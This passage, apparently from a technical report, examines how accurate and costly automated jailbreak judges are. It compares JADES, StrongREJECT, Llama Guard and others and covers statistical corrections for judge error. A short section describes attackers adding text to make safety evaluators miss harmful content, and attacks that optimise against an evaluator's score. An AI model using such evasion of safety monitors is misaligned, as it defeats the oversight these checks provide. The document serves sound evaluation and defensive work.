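Chu and colleagues' evaluator, JADES, splits the request into up to five weighted sub-questions. It removes irrelevant sentences from the response, finds those that address each sub-question and scores each partial answer from 0 to 1. The final score is the weighted average, and anything above 0.25 counts as a successful jailbreak. In one published example, a model asked how to make a bomb listed flour, sugar and other baking ingredients. The response scored 0 for materials, 0.25 for assembly and 0 for detonation. Assembly had a weight of 0.45, so the total was about 0.11 and the response counted as a failed jailbreak.

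Mu compared six evaluators on two human-labelled sets. Five need a general-purpose model as the judge, and Mu used the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model for all of them so that differences between models wouldn't affect the comparison. The sixth was the older HarmBench classifier. On the first set, 400 pairs from the JADES study, JADES was 92.3% accurate, StrongREJECT 89.5% and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. The second set comes from *JailMeter*, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, which presents an evaluator that extracts the relevant parts of a response before judging them. This set has 330 pairs and no outright refusals. JADES was 95.2% accurate on it and StrongREJECT 93.0%, compared with 85.5% for JailbreakBench's judge, which only prompts the model for a yes-or-no verdict.

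Chu and colleagues don't state how many calls JADES makes, but its design implies seven per response with three sub-questions and eleven with five. The evaluator splits each request into sub-questions once and stores the result. Each response then needs one call to remove irrelevant sentences, plus two calls per sub-question, one to find the matching sentences and one to score them. Wu and colleagues put the cost of JADES close to that of their own evaluator, which makes about eight calls.

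If each call costs as much as an ordinary verdict, JADES would cost $1,225 on the common workload with Luna, $1,050 more than StrongREJECT. On the second set, the published percentages imply that JADES missed 6 of 73 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 10 of 257 harmless ones, while StrongREJECT missed 8 and wrongly flagged 15. At those rates, JADES would make about 20,000 fewer errors on the common workload, mostly false alarms, at an extra cost of about five cents per error avoided. With Fable, the same improvement would cost an extra $84,000, or about four dollars per error avoided.

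Five cents is a good price if the gain is real, but this estimate depends on a difference of seven responses. Randomness could account for some of the seven, because Mu ran the judge at a setting that makes its output partly random. The first set is harder to interpret. Mu counts partial successes as successes, so 255 of the 400 responses should be harmful by the original labels, but the published scores for JADES imply only about 211.

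Wu and colleagues found the opposite order on part of the same data. They left out the partial successes, which reduced the first set to 262 pairs, and used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The last two columns below come from the published precision and recall, and the final column applies the error rates to the common workload.

| Evaluator | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Wrong verdicts per million |
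|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 92.0% | 100% | 14.5% | 138,000 |
| Plain judge | 87.0% | 75.9% | 4.1% | 51,000 |
| JADES | 81.3% | 65.0% | 5.5% | 70,000 |

StrongREJECT is the most accurate on this set, where 45% of the responses are harmful, but it would make the most mistakes on the common workload, where only 5% are. The plain judge misses a quarter of the harmful responses but would make far fewer mistakes on that workload because it raises fewer false alarms. Harmless responses in ordinary traffic are probably easier to recognise than failed jailbreaks, so the real error counts may be lower for all three. The ranking could still change with the share of harmful responses.

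Wu and colleagues raised JADES's F1 score from 75.6% to 87.9%, at no extra cost, by lowering its threshold from 0.25 to 0.05. Chu and colleagues had taken the 0.25 from research on rating scales, and they acknowledge that it may not suit jailbreaks. In their own test on all 400 pairs, with GPT-4o as the judge, JADES agreed with the human labels 98.5% of the time. The three studies show that a procedure's accuracy depends heavily on the threshold and on the model that runs it. A keyword rule was about 87% accurate in Chu and colleagues' test, the same as StrongREJECT's fine-tuned scorer, so the data may also be too easy to show which evaluators are good and which are mediocre.

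### Specialist science questions

Dangerous science questions ought to favour a knowledgeable judge. Jiang and colleagues compared evaluators on responses from six models to questions about subjects such as chemistry, biology and pharmacology. Their published scores fit a final sample of 1,130 responses, of which 641 were unsafe, and imply these error rates:

| Evaluator | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
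|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 judge | 85.2% | 98% | 31% |
| Llama Guard | 84.9% | 80% | 9% |
| o3 judge | 84.2% | 96% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 judge | 84.0% | 99% | 35% |
| o4-mini judge | 80.1% | 87% | 29% |
| Keyword rule | 63.8% | 76% | 52% |
| WildGuard | 62.0% | 35% | 2% |

GPT-5 got only four more verdicts right than Llama Guard, but it missed far fewer unsafe responses (15, compared with 126) and wrongly flagged more safe ones (152, compared with 45). GPT-5 is clearly the better choice for finding failures. Without a correction, it would be a bad choice for estimating the rate of harm when harm is rare, because at these false-positive rates it would raise about 295,000 false alarms on the common workload, compared with 87,000 for Llama Guard.

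The four judges differed in price and ability, but they used the same instructions and had similar false positive rates. Under those instructions, any direct compliance counts as a violation, even if the answer is only partly correct or is presented as educational. The human raters may have been more lenient. If so, a larger model would keep producing the same false positives, and only changing the instructions would reduce them.

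In this newer comparison, OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, was about as accurate as GPT-4.1, which doesn't. The smaller o4-mini, which also reasons, did worse than both. The models differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean test of reasoning, but it offers little support for paying nearly four times as much per verdict.

Jiang and colleagues used Llama Guard to decide which prompts belonged in the benchmark, and then drew a sample with equal numbers of responses that it had labelled safe and unsafe. Its accuracy could therefore be quite different on another set of science questions.

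### Panels of judges

A panel helps most when its members make different mistakes. If three judges each wrongly flag 10% of harmless responses, and their errors are independent, a majority vote wrongly flags only 2.8%. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote still wrongly flags 10% and costs three times as much as a single judge.

Real panels fall somewhere in between, and a majority vote can make results worse. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) used a panel of three guard models to test systems that look up documents before answering. Pairwise kappas between the models ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. On questions about fraud and scams, Llama Guard flagged 14.8% of responses, WildGuard 16.2% and ShieldGemma 0.2%. Because ShieldGemma flagged so few, a majority almost always required both of the other models to flag the same response, and the panel flagged 13.0%. A tester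 looking for responses that help with phishing would do better to drop ShieldGemma and read everything that either of the others flags.

A panel whose members define harm differently has a similar problem. The seven judges in Jeon and colleagues' study agreed poorly, and their majority verdict doesn't correspond to any one written definition. It is usually better to give the same instructions to several models, preferably from different companies. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* does this with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-flash, and neither company makes any of the models under test.

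### Facts that the judge lacks

A judge may be unable to tell whether a convincing answer is correct. Wu and colleagues collected 154 responses in which models gave deliberately wrong answers instead of refusing. A plain judge labelled 57.8% of them successful jailbreaks, JADES 79.2% and StrongREJECT 95.5%. Rewarding specific, convincing detail seems to make a judge easier to fool with invented detail. However, nobody checked that each answer was wrong. A tester measuring willingness to help might also count them all as model failures anyway.

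Their own evaluator, SEAV, breaks a response into steps, checks each one with a web search and then checks whether their order is workable. It reduced the share to 42.2%, but it costs about $200 per thousand responses, or $200,000 for the common workload. Changing the judge model had a larger effect. With an external search service, SEAV flagged 41.6% of the responses when it ran on Gemini 3 Flash and 18.2% on GLM-5, an open Chinese model.

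Fact-checking works better when a reliable source contains the answer. Chu and colleagues wrote 50 harmful questions with answers on Wikipedia and collected 200 responses to them. Letting JADES look up facts raised its accuracy from 85% to 97%. Looking up facts didn't help with the deliberately wrong answers. JADES called 81.8% of them successful, up from 79.2% without it.

Finding the correct answer once and including it in the judge's prompt is much cheaper. Indira Saravanan and Fraser gave Claude Opus 4.7 a reference answer for each harmful question and asked whether the response matched it. On 100 examples, its kappa with human raters was 0.90 to 0.92. A 200-token reference answer would add $20 to the common workload with Luna, plus the cost of preparing one answer per question. This method suits questions with a definite answer. It can't determine whether an essay or a phishing email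 is harmful, and a correct answer may still be harmless in context.

### Deciding what to buy

Testers can best decide how to improve a judge by reviewing a sample of its mistakes. If the judge interprets the response correctly but applies a different standard from the human raters, the tester should rewrite the instructions or move the threshold, since a larger model can't replace that work. If the judge misreads the response, perhaps because it is long, technical or in another language, a larger model is more likely to help. If the judge scores vague or incomplete answers too highly, it makes sense to split the request into parts, as JADES was designed to do.

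None of these studies compares the newest small and large models as judges on the same human labels, so the benefit of paying for Sol or Fable is unknown. A tester can first compare Fable with Luna on 500 labelled responses, which costs about $7 for Fable and 9 cents for Luna. If Fable corrects only a handful of Luna's mistakes, the tester can avoid spending another $13,825 on the full run.

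## Checking an evaluator before relying on it

Published error rates describe how an evaluator did on someone else's responses. To find out how it does on the planned test, the tester has to label some of that test's responses by hand:

1. Fix the evaluator's instructions, model version and threshold, using separate practice data.
2. Run the evaluator on the test and draw a random sample of the responses.
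3. Ask two people to label each sampled response under the test's own definition of harm, without seeing the evaluator's verdict, and a third to settle disagreements.
4. Calculate recall and the false positive rate, each with a confidence interval, for the whole sample and then for each attack type, language and tested model.

A tester who rewrites an evaluator's instructions until its verdicts match the labelled sample will overestimate its accuracy on other responses, because the instructions have been fitted to that sample. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) therefore recommends keeping the tuning data separate from the data used to measure accuracy. It suggests at least 30 human labels per condition, but that is far too few to measure recall when harm is rare, since 30 random responses from the common workload would include only one or two harmful ones.

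People also disagree about what is harmful. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), expert clinicians rating replies about mental health agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. On labels like these, a gap of a few points between two evaluators means little. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 responses, and after they had settled their disagreements, 108 were still ambiguous or only partly compliant. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of the other 132, or 78%. The audit deliberately included extra cases on which automatic judges disagreed, so this figure doesn't estimate GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary responses. The tester should decide before labelling how to count partial compliance, since it can make up a large share of the sample.

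### Calculating the error rates

These rates are easy to miscalculate by dividing by the wrong total. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) checked its judge against 270 human labels and found 26 missed violations and 10 false alarms. It divided both counts by all 270 responses, reporting a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7%. The published precision implies that about 194 responses were harmful and 76 harmless, so the correct rates, 26/194 and 10/76, are both about 13%. On the common workload, a false positive rate of 13% would produce about 125,000 false alarms, compared with 35,000 at the reported rate.

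The study also calls its attack success rates conservative lower bounds, because the judge produced more false negatives than false positives. It did so only because most of the sample was harmful. With false negative and false positive rates both at 13%, the judge would overestimate the harmful rate in any sample that was less than half harmful.

An evaluator and human raters can count similar numbers of unsafe responses even when the evaluator makes many errors, because false alarms and misses can cancel out. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), human raters judged 136 of 300 responses unsafe and GPT-4o judged 150 unsafe, which could mean 14 false alarms and no misses, or 60 false alarms and 46 misses.

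If an evaluator catches 45 of 50 harmful responses, its measured recall is 90%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. This range is a Wilson interval, which is more reliable than the simplest textbook formula when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. For a measured rate p from n labels, the 95% interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

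The table shows how the interval narrows with more labels, and how many random responses someone must label to find that many harmful ones.

| Harmful responses in the sample | Interval if recall measures 90% | Labels needed at a 5% harmful rate | Labels needed at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70–97% | 400 | 20,000 |
| 50 | 79–96% | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| 100 | 83–94% | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| 400 | 87–93% | 8,000 | 400,000 |

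At the $1 per label assumed earlier, even 1,000 labels cost more than five times as much as running GPT-6 Luna on the whole common workload. A second rater doubles the labeling cost.

Harmless responses are easier to find than harmful ones, but confirming a very low false positive rate still takes many labels. If an evaluator produces no false positives on n harmless responses, its true false positive rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, the tester needs about 3,000 harmless responses with no false positives.

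### When harmful responses are rare

The effect of the harmful rate on precision can be calculated directly:

precision = recall × harmful rate / [recall × harmful rate + false positive rate × (1 − harmful rate)]

Here is an evaluator with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, applied to a million responses:

| Harmful rate | Harmful responses caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
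| 5% | 45,000 | 19,000 | 70% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 19,980 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 19,998 | 0.4% |

If 0.1% of responses are harmful and the evaluator's false positive rate is 2%, only about 4% of its flags are correct, and it flags 21 times as many responses as are actually harmful. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.09%.

Real services deal with rates this low. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% contained signs of suicidal thoughts. Bad replies to those messages would be even rarer.

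A small random sample can't measure the false positive rate precisely enough in such cases. Four false alarms among 200 harmless responses give an interval of 0.8% to 5%, so at a harmful rate of 0.1%, precision could be anywhere from 2% to 10%. Labelling 200 of the flagged responses gives a much more precise estimate. In the 0.1% example, the evaluator flags 20,880 responses. If 9 of the 200 turn out to be harmful, between 92% and 98% of all flags are false alarms, or 19,100 to 20,400 responses. This puts the false positive rate between 1.9% and 2.0%.

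Recall is harder to estimate, because the missed responses are among those the evaluator passed. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, studied this problem for social media platforms, which EU law requires to report the accuracy of their automated moderation. By their calculation, estimating a rate to within a fifth of its value takes 865 random labels if the rate is 10%, 9,508 if it is 1%, and 95,941 if it is 0.1%. In the 0.1% example, the evaluator misses 100 harmful responses among the 979,120 it passes. Estimating that share to within a fifth would take nearly half a million labels.

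When failures are rare, collecting enough harmful responses from ordinary traffic to measure an evaluator's recall is too expensive. Testers can instead measure recall on harmful responses collected another way, such as from jailbreak tests of the same model. The result applies to rare failures in ordinary traffic only if those failures look similar to the test examples, so testers should report where the examples came from.

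### Sampling flagged and unflagged responses separately

When a moderate share of responses is harmful, the tester can estimate recall by stratified sampling, which means dividing the responses into groups, labelling a random sample of each and scaling up the results. Wei and colleagues used this method to evaluate a filter that removed any comment containing one of ten keywords. They tested it on 1.7 million news comments, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate, but it caught only 33% of the toxic comments.

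This example uses the common workload and an evaluator that flags 64,000 responses. The tester splits the unflagged responses by score. If the evaluator gives no scores, a second cheap evaluator can sort them.

| Group | Responses | Labelled | Found harmful | Responses per label | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 64,000 | 200 | 141 | 320 | 45,120 |
| Passed, score near the threshold | 50,000 | 300 | 24 | 167 | 4,000 |
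| Passed, low score | 886,000 | 500 | 1 | 1,772 | 1,772 |

Estimated recall is 45,120 divided by the estimated total of 50,892, or 89%. The false positive rate is 2.0%. Without the reweighting, the same 1,000 labels would give a harmful rate of 17% and a false positive rate of 7%, because flagged responses make up a far larger share of the sample than of the workload.

The one harmful response among the 500 labeled in the low-score group represents 1,772 responses. With only one found, the true number of harmful responses in that group could be anywhere from about 300 to 10,000. Because of this uncertainty alone, recall could be anywhere from 76% to 91%. Extra labels should therefore go mainly to the low-score group rather than the flagged responses.

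Wei and colleagues recommend a small pilot sample from each group to decide how to divide the remaining labels. For estimating an overall rate, the best number for each group is proportional to

group size × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of harmful responses in the group. Large groups get more labels, and so do groups where harmful and harmless responses are mixed. To estimate the share of toxic comments that the keyword filter had missed, they needed 2,247 random labels. Sorting the comments into eight groups with a trained classifier, with 50 pilot labels in each, reduced this to about 940. A poor sorting classifier wastes labels but doesn't bias the estimate, because people still decide which comments are toxic. A simulation in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) also found a benefit, with the spread of a recall estimate falling from 0.034 to 0.014.

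*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) also chooses which items to label within each group. It picks items more often if the classifier seems likely to be wrong about them, then gives those items less weight in the estimate. For an image classifier with a 1% error rate, 100 labels chosen this way gave an estimate with about a ninth of the squared error of random sampling. On several other datasets, the gains were only about 1.4 to 1.7 times. Every item must have some chance of selection, or errors that the classifier makes confidently will never appear in the sample.

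The best split between harmful and harmless labels also depends on how the tester will use the results. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the uncertainty in a harmful rate after correcting it for the evaluator's errors. For an evaluator with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate, at a harmful rate of 5%, the best ratio under this formula is about nine harmless labels to one harmful label. The paper suggests finding the right ratio with a pilot of about ten labels of each kind. A tester looking for failures needs to know the evaluator's recall, and should put much more effort into finding harmful examples.

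### Why one overall figure isn't enough

An evaluator's overall flag rate can hide its failure to detect one kind of harm. In the panel that Indira Saravanan and Fraser used, ShieldGemma flagged almost no fraud. It still flagged 17% of all responses, between Llama Guard's 14% and WildGuard's 20%, because it flagged more responses about explosives and chemical weapons than either of them.

An evaluator's reliability also depends on the language. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation* compared GPT-4o with Claude Haiku 4.5 on responses in ten languages. In English, GPT-4o labelled 305 responses safe and 9 unsafe, and Claude labelled 307 safe and 8 unsafe. In Swahili, GPT-4o labelled 88 safe and 94 invalid, while Claude labelled 111 safe and 71 invalid. The study correctly describes the overall differences as minor, but someone testing a model in Swahili needs the Swahili figure. *IndicSafeEval*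 (2026) found that attack success rates measured by humans and by the judge differed by 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the Indian language. These gaps matter little in the main results, where attacks succeed about 70% of the time or more, but they would equal or exceed a harmful rate of 5%.

Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. Five attacks, four languages and three models make 60 combinations, so 50 harmful responses for each would mean 3,000 in total. Checking each factor separately leaves 12 groups, and every labelled response counts towards three of them. The tester can then add labels for the combinations that matter most to the conclusions.

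Some combinations of classifier and model give unexpected results. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate on Llama 3.1's responses to plain harmful requests and 58% accurate on the larger Gemma model's.

### The near-chance audit

Those figures come from the most pessimistic large audit of safety evaluators, published by Schwinn and colleagues in March 2026. They ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, and compared human labels with the verdicts of four specialised safety evaluators: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. On a balanced set of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, the evaluators' accuracy was often close to 50%, the level expected by chance. Changing the threshold didn't help much. JailJudge's AUROC on Llama 3.1's responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attacks, where 0.5 is chance.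 Combining evaluators didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

The audit covers only responses that a fifth evaluator, StrongREJECT's fine-tuned scorer, had already flagged as harmful. The researchers chose these because most attack attempts fail obviously, and labelling the failures would have used up the budget. As a result, every harmless response in the audit is one the scorer had wrongly flagged, and the audit includes few of the plain refusals that evaluators easily classify correctly.

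An evaluator can be near chance on the responses StrongREJECT flagged and still have a low false positive rate overall. Suppose StrongREJECT wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, and a second evaluator wrongly flags half of those but only 1% of the other harmless responses. The second evaluator's overall false positive rate would be about 3.5%. The audit also can't measure recall across the whole test, since nobody labelled the harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed.

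The paper's claim that judges do little better than a coin flip in adversarial testing is too broad. It applies to hard cases, and to specialised evaluators from 2024 rather than the general-purpose models that testers can now use as judges. In *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of models that read both text and images, GPT-5 agreed with human labels an average of 93% of the time across ten languages. Some results still depend on hard cases, especially for attacks that rely on repeated sampling, one of which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request in the audit.

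Several of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. It gives the number of labels as both 6,642 and 6,442. The first must be right, because the researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired people to label another 4,272. The paper also reports that 1,437 responses (78%) were harmful and 5,205 (22%) were harmless. The percentages are swapped, since the paper also reports that responses became less common as the harmfulness score rose. StrongREJECT was therefore right about only 22% of the responses it flagged.

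The researchers propose a smaller benchmark of the 41 requests on which evaluators were most accurate. Evaluators average 70% accuracy on these, compared with 57% on all 100 according to the paper's text and 53% according to a figure caption. Dropping the other requests makes the measurements more reliable, but the test covers fewer harms and keeps those that evaluators already recognise best.

### Style and manipulation

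An evaluator's errors can change even when the harmful content stays the same. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses from JailbreakBench as bullet points, news reports and stories. Human labels for the new versions matched those for the originals at least 99% of the time. The table shows how many of the 50 harmful responses each evaluator missed.

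| Evaluator | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The HarmBench classifier's false negative rate rose from 12% to 36% when the responses were written as stories. Fifty examples are enough to show that this increase is real, but not to measure it precisely. WildGuard's smaller increase could be chance. Llama Guard 3's false negative rate did not rise, but its false positive rate rose from 12% to 18%.

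An evaluator that misses more harmful responses when they are written as stories could distort a comparison between models. If two models each complied with 50 of 100 harmful requests, one in plain prose and the other in stories, the HarmBench classifier would flag about 44 of the first model's harmful responses and about 32 of the second's. Role-play attacks tend to produce stories, which is another reason to check the evaluator on each attack type separately.

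Attackers can also add text to a response to mislead an evaluator. Eiras and colleagues found that such additions could make WildGuard, the most accurate of the four on the original responses, miss all 50 harmful ones, even though the harmful content was still there. The HarmBench classifier was harder to mislead, so accuracy on ordinary responses doesn't predict resistance to manipulation. Some attacks also use an evaluator's score to guide their search for a successful prompt, which can select for responses that fool that evaluator. Testers should score the final results with a different evaluator and read a sample of both flagged and unflagged responses from these attacks.

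### When the judge changes

Suppose a test reports a harmful rate of 4% in January and 6% in June. The tested model may have become less safe, or the judge may have become stricter. Scoring January's saved responses again with June's judge tests this directly. If June's judge rates 5.8% of them harmful, the change in the judge accounts for almost all of the increase.

Changing the judge can have large effects, though most of the evidence comes from outside safety testing. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in judges that grade essays. All five changed how severely the judge marked, some making it harsher and others more lenient, and some of the newer versions agreed less with human graders. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), switching from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 replaced 59% of the proposals in a review system's top 30%. The new version gave 93% of all proposals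 the same score.

Requesting a fixed version from the provider should prevent this, but one study suggests it may not always work. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment run in May and again in June 2026 with the same dated version of GPT-4o. An effect that appeared in all eight runs in May was exactly zero in all eight in June. According to the paper, a silent update is the only plausible explanation. However, a fault in the experiment's software could also produce exact zeros, so this single case is weak evidence.

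For continuous monitoring, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a method that separates changes in the product from changes in the judge. A cheap judge scores every response at $0.000195 per call, and a stronger judge scores a sample at $0.00156 per call. The stronger judge's scores reveal a decline in the product, as long as that judge stays the same. To check this, the method regularly uses the stronger judge to re-score "anchors", a fixed set of items with human labels. If the anchors' scores move, the judge must have changed.

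In Li's main setup, the stronger judge scores 30% of responses and re-scores one of 200 anchors after every five responses. For a million responses, the cheap judge costs $195, the sampled scores $468 and the anchors $312, for a total of $975, compared with $1,560 for using the stronger judge on everything. These prices assume only 600 input tokens and 30 output tokens per call, so the common workload would cost more.

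Testing for a change after every new anchor score creates many opportunities for a false alarm. In simulations where nothing had changed, an ordinary significance test repeated this way raised a false alarm in 75% of runs. Li instead keeps a running product, updated with each anchor score, that tends to grow if the judge's agreement with the human labels has changed. With five rating scales, the alarm sounds when the product passes 100, which keeps the chance of a false alarm below 10% however long the monitoring lasts.

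Li tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, a slightly more lenient judge. The method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With only 50 anchors, re-scored a quarter as often, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. Stricter instructions were a harder test because they lowered the scores and made the product look worse. The method still identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset. It was less reliable at detecting real declines in the product, catching 41 of 60.

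These experiments measured the quality of answers and summaries, not safety. A safety version would need many harmful anchors, because a judge that had started to miss violations would still score harmless anchors correctly. Someone who only runs occasional offline tests can re-score all the anchors before each run. Scoring 200 anchors of the common workload's length costs about 4 cents with Luna and $2.80 with Claude Fable 5.2.

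Anchors can't detect errors that appear because the tested model has changed. If a new model writes its harmful answers as stories, an unchanged judge may miss more of them while scoring the old anchors as before. Checking the judge on each new model therefore requires some freshly labelled responses from that model.

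## Estimating a harmful rate on a fixed budget

An estimated harmful rate can contain both random error and bias. Random error depends on which responses are sampled, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Bias comes from the evaluator's mistakes and stays the same regardless of sample size.

The GPT-4 judge in the first section's table would label 8.9% of the common workload harmful, which is 3.9 percentage points above the true rate of 5%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error, is √(q(1 − q)/n) for a share q measured on n independent responses. With a million responses it is only 0.03 points, so the tester would publish a 95% interval of about 8.9% to 9.0%, which excludes the true rate. A thousand randomly chosen human labels have a much larger standard error, 0.69 points, but no bias if the labels are correct. An estimate from just 31 such labels would typically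 be about as accurate as the judge's estimate from a million responses.

The direction of the bias depends on the harmful rate. As Lee and colleagues show, an evaluator reports too high a rate when the true rate is below

false positive rate / (false positive rate + false negative rate)

and too low a rate when it is above. For this judge the crossover is at 27%, which is why it slightly underestimated the harmful rate in its original sample, where 38% of responses were harmful.

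### Correcting for known error rates

The first section gave the reported rate as recall × harmful rate + false positive rate × (1 − harmful rate). Solving this for the harmful rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and which is now common in medical screening:

harmful rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

For the GPT-4 judge, this is (8.94% − 4.84%) / (86.84% − 4.84%), or 5%.

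The correction is exact only if the tester knows the error rates exactly. In practice they come from a limited number of labels, and their uncertainty carries over into the result. Lee and colleagues, who brought the estimator to LLM judges in 2025, give its approximate variance, the square of its standard error:

variance = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − h)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + h² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)²

Here q is the reported rate, n the number of responses scored, h the corrected harmful rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. The tester measured f on m₀ responses labelled harmless and r on m₁ labelled harmful. Lee and colleagues also add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each measurement to keep the interval reliable with few labels.

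The judge's error rates come from 62 harmless and 38 harmful responses. With so few labels, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.2 points, nearly as large as the bias it removes. Labelling 100 random responses from the workload and ignoring the judge would give a standard error of 2.2 points.

A weak evaluator makes the correction unstable because the denominator, r − f (Youden's J), is small. A one-point error in the estimated false positive rate moves the corrected rate by 1.2 points for the GPT-4 judge and by 2.8 points for the keyword rule in the same table. If J is zero, the evaluator flags harmful and harmless responses at the same rate, and no formula can recover the harmful rate from its verdicts. The corrected rate can also be negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a judge that checked whether recommended items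 existed in a catalogue. On a film dataset with only three labelled examples of non-existent items, three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

Lee and colleagues also worked out when the correction beats averaging the same number of human labels. If the harmful rate is 5% and the evaluator's two error rates are equal, their condition requires each error rate to be below about 4.2%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and none met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

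The Rogan–Gladen estimator needs so many labels because it uses them only to measure error rates, without using the share of labelled responses that were harmful. For the same reason, it still works when that share differs from the share in the test. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, the true rate was 50% in the test and ranged from 25% to 75% in the labelled set. Of the corrections they tried, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased. A tester can therefore collect extra harmful examples or reuse labels from an earlier test, provided that recall and the false positive rate are the same in both sets.

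An evaluator's error rates may differ between the models being compared. Suppose two models are both harmful 5% of the time. The evaluator has 90% recall on both, but its false positive rate is 2% on the first and 4% on the second. If the tester corrects both results with the first model's error rates, the second model appears to be harmful 7.2% of the time. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that dividing by J magnifies such a mismatch. With real exam questions, sharing one set of error rates between two models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. For one judge marking biology answers, J was 0.09 on one model and 0.38 on the other. A tester should measure J separately for each model before sharing error rates between them, but this uses some of the labels that sharing was meant to save.

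### Correcting with a random sample

Prediction-powered inference removes bias without estimating recall or the false positive rate. A cheap evaluator scores all N responses, and a more expensive rater, human or automatic, scores a random sample of n. With G as the cheap score and H as the expensive one,

estimated rate = average of G over all N + average of (H − G) over the n sampled responses

If the cheap evaluator reports a rate 3.9 points too high, the second average will come out near −3.9 points and cancel the bias. The variance has one term for each average:

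variance = (variance of G)/N + (variance of H − G)/n

The first term is tiny when N is a million. The second depends on how often the two raters disagree, so the method improves on the n expensive ratings alone only if H − G varies less than H.

For the GPT-4 judge on the common workload, it varies slightly more. A tuned version called PPI++ fixes this by reducing the weight of the cheap scores:

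estimated rate = average of H over the sample + λ × (average of G over all N − average of G over the sample)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the cheap evaluator, and setting it to 1 gives roughly the plain version. When N is much larger than n, the best λ is the covariance of H and G divided by the variance of G, which the tester can estimate from the sample. For this judge, the best λ is 0.48. The table compares the methods on the common workload with 1,000 random human labels, assuming the judge's error rates stay the same.

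| Method | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts on a million responses | 3.9 | 0.03 |
| Rogan–Gladen | About 0 | 0.86 |
| Prediction-powered, plain | 0 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 human labels alone | 0 | 0.69 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | About 0 | 0.54 |

The order of the three corrections agrees with the theory in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which proves that plain prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and that for yes-or-no verdicts the tuned version has the smallest variance possible without further assumptions. The tester would need about 1,650 human labels to match the tuned version's 0.54 points without the judge. At $1 per label, the judge's verdicts are worth about $650, and they would cost $175 at GPT-6 Luna's price.

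Tuning amounts to recalibrating the judge. Of the responses this judge flags, 49% are harmful, compared with 0.7% of those it passes. The tester can therefore count each flagged response as 0.49 of a harmful response and each passed response as 0.007.

The random sample should consist of the same units that the rate counts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, an attack called PAIR generates up to nine responses to each harmful request, and the keyword rule counts the request as a success if any response contains no listed refusal phrase. To correct that rate, the expensive rater must read all the responses to each sampled request, since the rule may have missed a harmful one. Responses to the same prompt also tend to resemble each other, so a million responses to a thousand prompts contain far less information than a million independent ones. Sampling whole prompts and calculating the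 standard error from the variation between prompts avoids overstating the precision of the estimate.

### How often to call the expensive rater

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the share of responses that the expensive rater should see. Their formula uses these quantities:

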